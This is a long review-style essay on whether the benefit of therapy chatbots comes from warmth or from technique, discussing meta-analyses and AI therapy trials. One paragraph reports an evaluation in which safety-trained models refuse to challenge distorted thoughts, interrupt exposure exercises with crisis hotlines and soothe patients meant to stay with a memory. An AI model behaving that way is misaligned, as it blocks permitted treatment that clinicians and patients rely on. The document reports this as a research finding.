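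In *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, Rilveria (2026) followed 54 pairs of clients and therapists in the Philippines over eight to ten sessions, distinguishing the client's views from the therapist's. Each person's view of the alliance mainly predicted their own view of the quality of the next session.

Proponents of the relationship reasonably reply that the correlation between alliance and outcome can't come entirely from the same person rating both. The correlation hardly shrinks when outside observers rate the alliance, and in the study by Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, patients rated the alliance while clinicians rated depression. However, even a clinician's rating depends on what the patient chooses to tell them.

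The survey also offers weak evidence for content. Patients' ratings of the session correlated at 0.72 with agreement on tasks, 0.67 with agreement on goals and 0.63 with the bond. The differences are modest, but even on a measure this favourable to the relationship, patients' satisfaction was slightly more closely related to agreement on tasks and goals than to the bond.

### Many roads to the same result

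The dodo bird verdict, that all serious therapies work about equally well, is the other main support for the relationship view. In *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019) argue that it would not settle the matter even if it were exactly right, because therapies could produce the same average results through different techniques. Depression affects how people think, what they do and how they treat others, so improvement in one area may spread to the rest. Cognitive therapy could teach a patient to question hopeless thoughts, which may lead them to start seeing friends again. Interpersonal therapy could help a patient start seeing friends first, and their hopeless thoughts may then become less frequent.

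This is a good argument against inferring a shared mechanism from equal results, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. It also makes the content view harder to test, since a content theorist can now explain equal results as easily as unequal ones.

Cuijpers and colleagues also doubt that anyone has shown the therapies to be equally effective. They put the smallest difference that a depressed patient would care about at roughly d = 0.24, and a trial needs 548 patients to detect it. Forty-six trials that compared CBT for depression with another therapy averaged 52 patients, enough to detect only a difference of 0.79 or more. The largest trial could detect a difference of 0.42. Taken individually, most of these trials would therefore find no significant difference whether or not the therapies differed by an amount that matters.

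Combining trials helps with this, and Wampold and colleagues did so in 1997, but they pooled different therapies for different problems. If exposure is much better for a few disorders and the choice of therapy doesn't matter for the rest, therapies will look about equal in the pooled result unless the exceptions are large or common enough to widen the overall spread.

### Differences between disorders

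If the content view is right, techniques should matter most where researchers have a good idea of what keeps a disorder going. Cuijpers and colleagues collected meta-analyses that compared one kind of therapy with others. The table gives some of their results. Positive numbers favour the treatment named.

| Problem | Treatment compared with other therapies | Comparisons | Difference (d) | 95% confidence interval |
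|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | Trauma-focused CBT | 10 | 0.48 | 0.14 to 0.83 |
| Eating disorders | CBT | 11 | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.46 |
| Psychotic disorders | CBT | 22 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.28 |
| Psychotic disorders | Befriending | 11 | −0.37 | −0.60 to −0.13 |
| Anxiety disorders | CBT | 13 | 0.14 | −0.08 to 0.35 |
| Depression | CBT | 41 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 |

Across 41 comparisons for depression, the advantage of CBT was almost exactly zero, with a narrow confidence interval. For PTSD, trauma-focused CBT, in which patients deal directly with the memory of the trauma, did better than other therapies by about half a standard deviation. The result for befriending, which offers friendly conversation without a therapeutic technique, is especially relevant to AI companions. People with psychotic disorders did worse with befriending than with other treatments, but supportive counselling was no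 worse than other therapies for the same patients (d = 0.00).

The evidence that exposure drives improvement in anxiety is mixed. For anxiety disorders as a group, the advantage of CBT could be due to chance. In one large analysis of social anxiety treatments, CBT did better than psychodynamic therapy by 0.56, but a combination of exposure and social skills training did not differ significantly from psychodynamic therapy. If exposure were the decisive ingredient, that combination should have outperformed psychodynamic therapy too.

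Two broader meta-analyses also challenged the dodo bird verdict. In 2010 David Tolin compared CBT only with other serious therapies and found it did better than psychodynamic therapy, but not interpersonal or supportive therapy. The advantage appeared only in patients with anxiety or depression. In 2014 Marcus and colleagues applied methods like those of the 1997 analysis to newer trials. CBT did slightly better on the symptoms a treatment was meant to change, but treatments hardly differed on secondary outcomes. A technique aimed at a particular problem should produce this pattern, whereas a caring relationship should presumably help a patient more generally.

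Common-factors theorists have two standard explanations for such differences. The first is that the losing therapy was not a serious one. When Wampold and colleagues re-examined a meta-analysis in which CBT had beaten other treatments for depression, its advantage disappeared against bona fide therapies. But this doesn't explain every case. CBT and eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing, in which patients recall the trauma while making guided eye movements, are both established treatments for PTSD, yet the second beat CBT by 0.43 in 11 comparisons.

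The other explanation is allegiance, the tendency of researchers to find that the therapy they believe in works best. Across 29 meta-analyses, a researcher's allegiance correlated 0.26 with the result, equivalent to a d of 0.54, which is larger than any difference in the table. Researchers may come to prefer a therapy after seeing it work, and the bias may be confined to poorly run trials. But many of the trials are poorly run; by the standards of Cuijpers and colleagues, only 10% of trials for panic disorder and 17% of those for social anxiety had a low risk of bias. The differences for PTSD and eating disorders are the best evidence that techniques matter, but allegiance could have inflated them.

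### Taking one ingredient out

Component studies test techniques more directly. Researchers give one group a complete treatment and another the same treatment without one component, or they add a component to an existing treatment for one group. Both groups get a therapist, a plausible explanation and something to do, so any difference in their outcomes should come from that component. In the earlier example of the sleepless user, one group might get the insomnia programme without the instruction to get out of bed after 20 minutes.

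The early results favoured the relationship view. Ahn and Wampold combined 27 such studies in 2001 and found no significant difference between treatments with and without the ingredient being tested. In 2013, Bell and colleagues analysed 66 studies and found that removing an ingredient made no significant difference, but adding one produced a small benefit, which seemed to grow after treatment ended. A later reanalysis did not confirm the long-term benefit. In 2019, a meta-analysis of 16 studies on depression found that complete treatments worked better than reduced ones, with an effect size of 0.21.

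Small samples are again the main problem. All but one of the studies in the 2019 analysis had at most 19% of the participants needed to detect the effect of a component. The exception was a well-powered trial that added training in emotion regulation to CBT for depression, and patients with the extra training did better. Three studies that added behavioural activation (getting depressed people to do more rewarding things) to cognitive restructuring also showed a benefit when their results were pooled.

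Cuijpers and colleagues question whether averaging these studies makes sense, because each one removes a different ingredient. If two ingredients are essential and ten are useless, the average effect of removing one will be close to zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that none matters. The disappointing average is therefore compatible with some ingredients mattering. But only a few have been shown to matter, and only one of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias.

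CBT for depression poses a further difficulty for the content view. If the treatment works by correcting distorted thoughts, it should correct them more than other treatments do. In a meta-analysis of 26 studies, CBT reduced distorted thinking, but on most measures not significantly more than other psychotherapies or antidepressants. Distorted thinking may be a cause of depression that several treatments can change, which would fit the many-roads argument, or it may be a symptom that fades when the depression does.

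In a 2012 meta-analysis, Cuijpers and colleagues estimated that about 33% of improvement in treatment for depression came from factors outside therapy, 50% from common factors and 17% from specific techniques. In a 2019 review, Cuijpers and colleagues urged great caution about these percentages, because the difference between counselling and specific therapies depended strongly on which treatment the researchers believed in. Still, the content view is weakest on depression, whichever kind of evidence one uses.

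### Treatment without a therapist

Self-help is perhaps the most natural test of the content view, because it gives people the instructions without a therapist. CBT has spread widely through books and online programmes, and many online trials are "unguided", meaning nobody supports the user through the exercises.

Unguided online CBT programmes work, though modestly for depression. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* combined 34 trials for depression and found an average effect size of 0.31 compared with control groups. This fell to 0.22 after the weakest trials were excluded and the estimate was corrected for unpublished results. For anxiety, the effect size was 0.45 before any correction. People can therefore improve without a relationship with a therapist.

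The trials separate the techniques from the therapist but not from expectation, so the techniques may not account for the whole effect. A person who starts an online course also gets an explanation of their problem and a reason to hope, which are common factors, and someone on a waiting list gets neither. A self-help text can also have a warm tone.

*Psychological Treatment of Depression in Primary Care* describes an analysis of 155 studies in which CBT for depression worked about equally well in individual sessions, in groups, by telephone or as guided self-help. In guided self-help, the patient works alone through a book or website with some support from a professional, so there was no detectable loss of benefit even with much less contact.

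Removing contact altogether seems to have drawbacks. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* summarises earlier research as showing that unguided programmes help significantly less than guided ones and that more people drop out. Direct comparisons have had mixed results. Among the trials in *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services*, one found no difference for depression, another found guidance better after four months but not after twelve, and a third found that guidance reduced fatigue more. In a trial for generalised anxiety, phone or email guidance raised completion rates but did not improve anxiety.

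The Swedish trial *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) made the comparison within a single programme. It assigned 263 adults to a waiting list, a nine-week online course without feedback, or the same course with written feedback about once a week. The course explained social anxiety and had participants test their fears and face situations they avoided. The feedback came from either a human therapist or an OpenAI model, and a psychologist checked each AI message before it went out. The researchers told half of each feedback group the truth about who wrote their feedback and misled the other half.

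| Comparison after treatment | Difference in social anxiety (d) |
|---|---|
| Any version of the course, compared with the waiting list | 1.23 in favour of the course |
| Course with feedback, compared with the course alone | 0.09 in favour of the course alone |
| AI feedback, compared with human feedback | 0.10 in favour of human feedback |

The first difference is very large, and the other two could easily be zero. Participants had expected human feedback to be more credible, but what they were told about its source had no detectable effect on their anxiety or the alliance they reported. On the face of it, nearly all of the effect came from the course rather than from personal contact.

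The trial provides only limited evidence. Only 20 of the 44 people who took the course alone completed the final questionnaire, and the course may have suited them better than it suited the others. The true effect of feedback could lie anywhere from 0.42 in its favour to 0.60 against it. Participants who were told that a human was writing to them rated this as slightly less likely than not, so the deception did not work very well. There was also slight evidence of an alliance effect, because people with a better alliance had somewhat lower anxiety in the next phase of treatment, while anxiety did not predict the later alliance. Hlynsson and colleagues regard this finding as exploratory and say that it would not remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

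If guidance does help, the benefit need not come from a bond. A guide can correct a badly planned exercise, which is content, or make it embarrassing to skip the week's work. The higher completion rates fit the second explanation. *Coach-Facilitated Web-Based Therapy Compared With Information About Web-Based Resources* notes that highly trained clinicians don't appear to be better guides than less qualified people, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on clinical expertise. It could still depend on warmth, since less qualified people can be warm too, but showing that would require comparing a warm guide with a cool one who sent the same corrections and reminders.

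### What the content view predicts for AI

If the content view is right, a chatbot that takes users with panic disorder through exposure should reduce panic more than an equally warm one that discusses their childhood. For depression, the evidence from human therapy gives little reason to expect a difference between two serious treatments, so a tie there would be little evidence either way. Trials for PTSD, eating disorders or specific fears would be more informative, particularly if they measured the symptom the technique is meant to change.

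Removing a useful ingredient should also reduce the benefit, even when the chatbot's manner stays the same. This is easier to test with AI than with human therapists, who differ from one another and may compensate for a missing technique with extra encouragement. With AI, researchers can use the same model in both groups and check every reply. Detecting an effect of 0.21, the size found in the 2019 component analysis, would take about 700 users. That is far more than most psychotherapy trials enroll, but a popular app could recruit that many.

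On this view, extra warmth should raise users' ratings of a chatbot much more than it improves their symptoms. Any improvement in symptoms from warmth should come from getting people to complete more of the exercises, as in the OCD studies. A warm chatbot should therefore reduce symptoms no more than a brisk one if users of both do the same amount of exposure. A user's sense of being cared for should not predict recovery once researchers account for early improvement and the work the user has done.

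Similar predictions apply outside therapy. If a user follows an AI's advice to stop answering their friends, the damage should be about the same whether the AI's tone was flat or affectionate. Persuasion experiments can test another prediction, that when an AI changes people's political opinions, its facts and arguments explain the change better than its friendliness does.

Under the many-roads argument, equal results from two good treatments can't refute the content view. A fairer test would have the same chatbot, in the same tone, deliver either exposure for panic or a sham exercise that users find equally convincing but that never brings them near what they fear. If the sham worked just as well in a trial large enough to detect a modest difference, that would be strong evidence against the content view, at least for panic.

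## The case that neither can be credited alone

The relationship view and the content view both depend on dividing the benefit of a conversation into a share for the bond and a share for what was said. But much of the benefit might come from something else, such as time, the user's own effort or the user's beliefs about the AI. Or the bond and the content might depend on each other so closely that dividing the credit between them makes no sense.

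### Time, disclosure and expectation

People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a few weeks later anyway. Some patients on the waiting list in the sham acupuncture trial reported adequate relief, and waiting-list groups in trials of AI therapy can improve too. For this reason, *Effects and Components of Placebos with a Psychological Treatment Rationale* (Gaab, Kossowsky and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a placebo response from a placebo effect. The response is all the improvement that follows a placebo, including spontaneous recovery and regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. The effect is only the difference in improvement between people who got the placebo and people who got nothing.

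The same distinction applies to chatbots. Suppose users' depression scores fall by five points in a month, while scores for people on a waiting list fall by three. The chatbot's warmth and advice together would then account for only two of the five points.

Putting a problem into words may also help by itself. A user who types out what happened in a quarrel has to put the events in order, and may notice something before the AI answers. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people disclosed their feelings during a 25-minute conversation and benefited whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human. If the listener's identity made no difference, some of the benefit may have come from describing their feelings. But the partner also replied, which may have helped. A better test would compare people who write to an AI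 that answers with people who write the same kind of account to nobody.

The remaining candidate is expectation, which the contextual model counts as a common factor. But a user can expect a great deal from an AI without feeling a bond with it. Researchers can study these expectations by keeping the text the same and changing what they tell people about its author.

### The same words from a different author

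Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied the real author and the stated author separately. People described a difficult situation, received a reply from either Bing Chat or another person, and were told, truthfully or falsely, which of the two had written it. They felt more heard when the AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it. In USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, Wakslak says the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out.

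The stated author affected how heard people felt about as much as the words did. This doesn't show that content mattered as much as the relationship, because changing the real author changes both tone and content. The AI offered more emotional support than the human writers and held back from practical suggestions, so its advantage may have come largely from its manner.

Rubin and colleagues (2025) kept the words constant more strictly. According to Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds, and read a reply that they believed came from either an AI or another participant. An AI had written every reply. Participants who believed a person had written theirs found it more empathic (d = 0.34). Zhao repeated the experiment as a class project with a newer model and 272 participants,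 and found a d of 0.47. The supposed author clearly affected whether the reply seemed to share the participant's feelings and to come from someone who cared, but had a smaller, non-significant effect on whether it seemed to understand those feelings.

Herbener and Damholdt offer an explanation they call the genuineness gap. When someone admits something shameful and another person responds kindly, the kindness is evidence that the first is still worth liking. A machine's kindness is not evidence of this if the user thinks the machine can't like anybody. A relationship theorist could therefore cite the label effect as support, since it suggests that people value the person behind the words. But the support is awkward, because the effect also implies that a warm manner loses some of its value when users know it comes from an AI.

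The label has mattered less in newer work. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed people advice for a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by humans. In their first experiment, readers preferred the AI's advice whatever its label, and the label had no significant effect. But 288 of 931 participants could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author. When the second experiment repeated the label on every page, readers rated advice labelled as human-written 0.26 standard deviations higher in quality, about half the 0.53 advantage of advice actually written by GPT-4. These readers were not going through a break-up themselves, and someone in distress may care more about who is answering.

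An AI label can even help. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, studied support after minor unpleasant experiences such as a rude remark. Participants who believed the support came from an AI were less afraid of being judged, and reported better wellbeing as a result. The researchers measured these effects immediately afterwards, so the benefit may not last. The same belief can apparently make a reply feel less caring but easier to accept. In political persuasion, the label seems to matter little. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved readers' support for policies by almost ten points out of 100. The shift was about one point smaller with an AI label than with a human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

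### The same AI with a different description

Users' beliefs about an AI's motives also matter. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. They told some participants that the chatbot cared about users' wellbeing, others that it had no motives, and others that it was manipulative. About half the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

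| Chatbot and rating | Described as caring | Described as having no motives | Described as manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3, effective at giving mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA, empathetic | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| ELIZA, effective at giving mental health advice | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

A caring description raised GPT-3's empathy rating by about 1.1 points compared with the neutral one, but had no significant effect on ELIZA's. Under the neutral description, the two systems' ratings differed by 2.7 points, a much larger gap. Expecting a chatbot to be caring evidently doesn't make it seem more empathetic when its replies make no sense.

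Unlike the label experiments, this one kept the system constant but let the text vary. According to Zewe's *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, people who believed the AI was caring wrote to it more positively, and it responded more positively in turn. Some of the higher ratings may therefore reflect better conversations. Because a user's beliefs can change the content of a conversation, the effects of the relationship and the content are even harder to separate.

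### ChatGPT and therapists on the common factors

In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI can write replies that display the common factors. Thirteen experts, most of them psychologists, and ChatGPT wrote replies to 18 short scenes from couple therapy. ChatGPT's prompt described the common factors. Then 830 people rated whether each reply understood the speaker, was caring, suited therapy, was relevant to different backgrounds, and was something a good therapist would say.

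ChatGPT averaged 27.72 and the therapists 26.12 on a scale from 5 to 35. Hatch and colleagues report this difference as an effect size (d) of 1.63, which seems far too large for a gap of 1.6 points. It would mean that ratings typically vary by only about one point. The ratings predicted by their model vary by about three, which would put d nearer 0.5.

The panel could hardly tell who had written what, correctly identifying 56% of the therapists' replies and 51% of ChatGPT's. Yet scores differed much more by guessed author than by actual author. Replies that readers attributed to a therapist averaged 29.46, and those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.78. Nobody assigned these beliefs at random, so the gap doesn't show that belief about the author matters more than the words. A reader may have attributed a reply to ChatGPT because it seemed clumsy. Hatch and colleagues also thought of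 this analysis only after seeing the data.

The higher score for ChatGPT is better evidence because readers received replies at random, but it applies only to single written replies. ChatGPT's replies were nearly twice as long, and nobody on the panel was the patient. The study shows that an AI can write text that onlookers recognise as good therapy, but not that the text would help a couple.

### Can relationship and content be separated?

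The other objection goes further, because it would apply even if researchers had removed the effects of time, disclosure and expectation. In 1986 Stephen Butler and Hans Strupp argued that psychotherapy researchers had borrowed the distinction between specific and nonspecific factors from drug trials, where it makes sense because a pill's chemistry is separate from the doctor's manner. The meaning of a therapist's technique, however, depends on the relationship between therapist and patient. A patient may find a remark about their marriage insightful from one therapist and insulting from another.

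Wampold similarly argues that placebo controls in medicine separate biological effects from psychological and social ones, but in psychotherapy both the technique and the relationship work by psychological and social means. A therapist can't deliver a technique without some relationship, and patients need a treatment to believe in before they can expect it to work. Enck and Zipfel (2019) note in *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* that the frequency and intensity of meetings count as a nonspecific effect in drug treatment but have very specific effects in psychotherapy.

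Inconsistent use of the word "nonspecific" has added to the confusion. Castonguay (1993) observed that researchers used it for anything that several therapies share, including insight and a sense of mastery, but also for elements that are not techniques at all. A shared element such as insight is different from the bond between therapist and client.

The objection also applies to AI. If an AI asks the user who sleeps badly after a divorce, "What goes through your mind when you're lying awake?", the question is content, and the answer may determine which exercise to suggest. The question also shows attention, and the user may feel cared for because it is a good one. Agreement is similar. "You're right to stop answering your friends" endorses a decision, but a lonely user may experience it mainly as warmth.

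This is a good reason not to infer causes from users' impressions, but a weaker reason to give up on experiments, which can vary what the AI writes and measure how the user's impression changes. If a well-chosen question makes an AI seem warmer, then content is one cause of perceived warmth. An AI can also agree curtly or disagree kindly, so tone can be separated from agreement even if users usually encounter them together. In *The Process of Change in Psychotherapy*, McAleavey and Castonguay (2015) suggest that the distinction between common and unique factors may be a "false dichotomy", but they limit this suggestion to comparisons of many face-to-face therapies. An AI's tone is easier to vary on its own than a therapist's.

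The relationship and the content will still be hard to separate in some replies. For example, it may be impossible to make the question about lying awake less caring without making it a worse question.

### Varying both at once

Suppose researchers run a two-by-two experiment, randomly assigning people to one of four versions of a chatbot. The chatbot either gives users an effective exercise or just chats about their problem, and its manner is either warm or cool. The table gives invented average improvements on a symptom scale.

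| Manner | Chat only | Effective exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 2 | 5 |
| Warm | 4 | 10 |

Warmth adds 2 points when the chatbot only chats (4 − 2) and 5 points when it gives the exercise (10 − 5), for an average effect of 3.5. The exercise adds 3 points when the chatbot is cool (5 − 2) and 6 when it is warm (10 − 4), for an average effect of 4.5. The interaction is the extra 3 points that warmth adds when the chatbot gives the exercise (5 − 2), perhaps because users who like the chatbot do the exercise more often.

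If the warm chatbot with the exercise had produced an improvement of 7 instead of 10, there would be no interaction. Warmth would add 2 points and the exercise 3, whichever was added first, and one could reasonably attribute 40% of the extra 5 points to warmth and 60% to the exercise.

With an improvement of 10, there are 8 extra points to explain, and each ingredient's share depends on which is added first. If warmth is added first, it gets 2 points, or 25%, and the exercise gets 75%. If the exercise is added first, it gets 3 points, or 37.5%, and warmth gets 62.5%. Using the average effects gives warmth 44% and the exercise 56%, but this divides the 3-point interaction equally, and nothing in the data justifies an equal split. Those 3 points exist only when both ingredients are present. Percentages like those that Cuijpers and colleagues estimated for common factors and techniques in depression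 assume that the two effects add up, with no interaction.

The 2 points that users gain from the cool chatbot without the exercise may come from time, disclosure or expectation. A waiting-list group would show how much of that gain would have happened without a chatbot.

Interactions are also hard to detect. With four equal groups, an interaction takes four times as many participants to detect as an average effect of the same size, because it is a difference between two differences, which is estimated less precisely. A trial that finds no interaction may have been too small to detect one.

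Gaab and colleagues tested the effects of warmth and explanation, separately and together, on 258 healthy students. All of them watched a video of pulsing green and yellow circles, shown by an experimenter who was either friendly and empathetic or neutral. Some were told that the video was a psychological treatment and that green activates "early conditioned emotional schemata", an explanation the researchers had made up. The others were given no such purpose for the video. The groups did not differ significantly after a few days, but they did a week after the second session. By then, stress had fallen by 0.40 standard deviations among students who got both the warm experimenter and the explanation. It was essentially unchanged with warmth alone or with neither (a rise of 0.01 in both cases), and had risen by 0.23 with the explanation alone.

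Averages are misleading here because the effect of each factor depended on the other. The explanation made a difference of about 0.4 when a warm person gave it, but its average effect, calculated from these figures, is about 0.1, which makes it look nearly useless. Warmth made no difference without the explanation and a difference of about 0.6 with it.

The students were not ill and the video had no active ingredient, so the experiment tested warmth combined with a convincing story, not with a technique that works. Warmth also does not always need an effective technique, since it helped with both the real and the sham treatment in the back pain study by Fuentes and colleagues.

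## Do chatbots with different therapeutic content get different results?

The relationship view predicts that an AI should get much the same results whichever serious therapy it delivers. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Swedish researchers Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first trial to compare two AI-delivered therapies directly. They randomly assigned 102 adults with social anxiety disorder to a psychodynamic chatbot, a CBT chatbot or a waiting list for four weeks.

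### One model, two therapies

Both chatbots ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and participants could message them at any time, up to 75 times a day. The psychodynamic chatbot encouraged users to notice the feelings underneath their anxiety, their defences against those feelings, and recurring patterns in their relationships. The CBT chatbot explained how anxiety works, helped users question anxious thoughts, and encouraged them to face feared situations and test their predictions. Participants did not know which therapy they had. The table gives results on a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, along with alliance ratings.

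| Result | Psychodynamic chatbot | CBT chatbot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score at the start | 39.2 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| Fall after four weeks, in points | 9.6 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| The same fall as an effect size (d) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Advantage over waiting list after treatment (d) | 0.43 | 0.18 | |
| Advantage over waiting list a month later (d) | 0.65 | 0.51 | |
| Score down by 30% or more a month later | 60% | 52% | 26% |
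| Alliance in week 4 (0 to 30) | 25.1 | 24.2 | |

After four weeks, neither chatbot was significantly better than waiting. People on the waiting list improved by 0.54 without treatment, which is about 70% of the psychodynamic group's improvement (0.79) and 75% of the CBT group's (0.72). Hlynsson and colleagues speculate that weekly questionnaires led people on the waiting list to notice and confront their own avoidance, or that the prospect of a new AI treatment gave them hope.

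A month later the gap had widened. The psychodynamic chatbot was now significantly better than the waiting list, while the CBT chatbot narrowly missed significance. But the psychodynamic group had started about 2.3 points below the other two, and the comparison with the waiting list didn't subtract this head start, so the result doesn't show that psychodynamic therapy suits chatbots better. The psychodynamic group improved by only 0.9 points more than the CBT group after treatment, and by 0.6 points less a month later. These differences are negligible on a 68-point scale.

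The two therapies therefore tied, as the dodo bird verdict would predict. The tie is weaker evidence for that verdict if neither therapy worked, since two useless treatments would also tie. The follow-up results suggest that the therapies did some good, but Hlynsson and colleagues concede that they can't yet show that the chatbots helped more than the passage of time and regular measurement would have.

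It is also unclear how different the two treatments were. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), an evaluation with more than 5,000 judgments, reports that models trained to be helpful and safe often disrupt the techniques they are supposed to deliver. They calmed patients who were meant to stay with a frightening memory, interrupted controlled exercises with crisis hotlines, and refused to challenge distorted thoughts. A CBT chatbot that does this is offering something closer to general support, and a psychodynamic chatbot might do the same.

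To guard against this, the Swedish system used a supervising AI agent to check each reply against the treatment protocol. But the researchers had encrypted all conversations on participants' phones to protect their privacy, so nobody could check afterwards what the chatbots had written or how often people had used them. The only evidence of a difference comes from users' comments. The CBT group praised the concrete steps, while the psychodynamic group valued help with understanding themselves and recognising patterns.

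### How many people a fair test would need

With 34 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference between the therapies. The standard error of the effect size is how far the estimate typically strays from the truth by luck. For two groups of n people each, it is about √(2/n), which here is √(2/34), or 0.24. By the usual standards, a trial should have an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% significance level. This requires the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach significance plus 0.84 to do so four times out of five. The smallest difference the trial could reliably detect was therefore 2.8 × 0.24, or about 0.7.

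Rearranging the formula gives the number of people needed per group:

n = 2 × (2.8/d)²

Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2, roughly the upper limit that Wampold and colleagues found between human therapies, takes 2 × 14², or 392 people per group. The Swedish trial had less than a tenth as many per group, and only 22 people in the psychodynamic group and 24 in the CBT group completed the questionnaire after treatment. With those numbers, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 or more.

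Showing that two therapies are equivalent takes slightly more people. Researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the true difference almost certainly lies within that margin in either direction. With a margin of 0.2, the 2.8 in the formula becomes about 2.93, and a trial of two equally effective therapies would need about 430 people per group.

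Still, the Swedish result rules out an advantage for CBT as large as the 0.56 found in one large analysis of social anxiety treatment by human therapists. The 95% confidence interval after treatment, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.8 in favour of psychodynamic therapy to 0.3 in favour of CBT. Either the advantage found with human therapists does not carry over to four weeks with a chatbot, or the CBT chatbot did not get people to do enough exposure.

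A trial with a bigger contrast in content has the same problem of size. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot designed for solution-focused therapy with ordinary ChatGPT and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. The therapy chatbot asked users about their problem and expectations, then guided them towards a solution or a small step they could take. The ChatGPT users were told to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks.

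On the main depression questionnaire, the therapy chatbot group did better than the questionnaire-only group by 0.47, and the ChatGPT group did better by 0.44. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. The difference between the two chatbots was 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0.46 in favour of the therapy chatbot to 0.39 in favour of ChatGPT, which is compatible with a medium advantage for either one. Dropout was high, at 37% or 52% depending on which published count one uses. Only 39% of the therapy chatbot group completed every session, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

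The lack of a clear difference still matters to anyone selling a specialised therapy chatbot, because the estimate provides no evidence that the added structure helped. It is less informative about whether content matters, because ChatGPT also asks questions, explains problems and suggests things to do. The comparison was therefore between structured and unstructured content, rather than between therapy and company alone.

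### Personal advice or a chat about hobbies

A null result is stronger evidence when the trial is large. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests.

For the people with a problem to discuss, the researchers varied three instructions to the model. The first was a safety prompt that drew on approaches such as CBT and goal-setting. The second asked for either concrete actions or general advice. The third gave or withheld the participant's demographic details, questionnaire answers and account of the problem. All combinations of these choices made eight versions, a 2×2×2 factorial design. This design is efficient because each choice splits the whole sample in half,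 so every participant helps to test all three.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. GPT-4o also gave the hobby group advice, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, although its only instruction was to keep to the topic. The trial therefore compared conversations about a problem that contained a lot of advice with conversations about a hobby that contained less.

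What people talked about clearly affected what they said they did afterwards, but it had little effect on how they felt. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group's well-being was 0.09 points lower than the hobby group's on a combined score from ten questionnaires, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby. After two to three weeks the difference was 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. This rules out all but a very small average benefit from discussing the problem instead of the hobby.

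This result fits the relationship view, in which a pleasant, attentive conversation produces the benefit whatever its topic. However, every participant talked to the AI, so the trial can't show whether the two kinds of conversation helped equally or neither helped. The participants were also a sample of the general public, and a single session of everyday advice is a weak test of what a treatment can do for someone who is ill.

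Neither the safety prompt nor the request for concrete actions detectably changed well-being or how many people followed the advice. But these instructions barely changed how much advice the model gave, so they may not have changed the content enough to affect either outcome.

Personal information had a small effect. It raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at follow-up by 0.05 points. Luettgau and colleagues think this happened because the model could fit its advice to the person's situation, which would be an effect of content. Some users may also have felt that the AI knew them, which would be an effect of the relationship, and the trial did not separate the two. Even with personal information, people who discussed a problem ended up no better off than those who discussed hobbies.

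People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who did not. The gap was slightly larger in the hobby group (0.17 points, compared with 0.11). Acting on almost any sensible suggestion may be good for people, as the contextual model holds. But participants chose whether to follow the advice, and those who did may have been readier to make changes in their lives.

### The same therapy, delivered differently

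Another approach is to keep the therapy the same and change who or what delivers it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, divided 90 young adults in China into three equal groups, which received CBT from a chatbot, CBT from a human or no treatment. The humans were ten trained and supervised students who pretended to be an AI. Both treatment groups therefore believed they were writing to a machine, so that belief can't explain any difference between their results. Both treatments consisted of two one-hour text conversations a week for four weeks.

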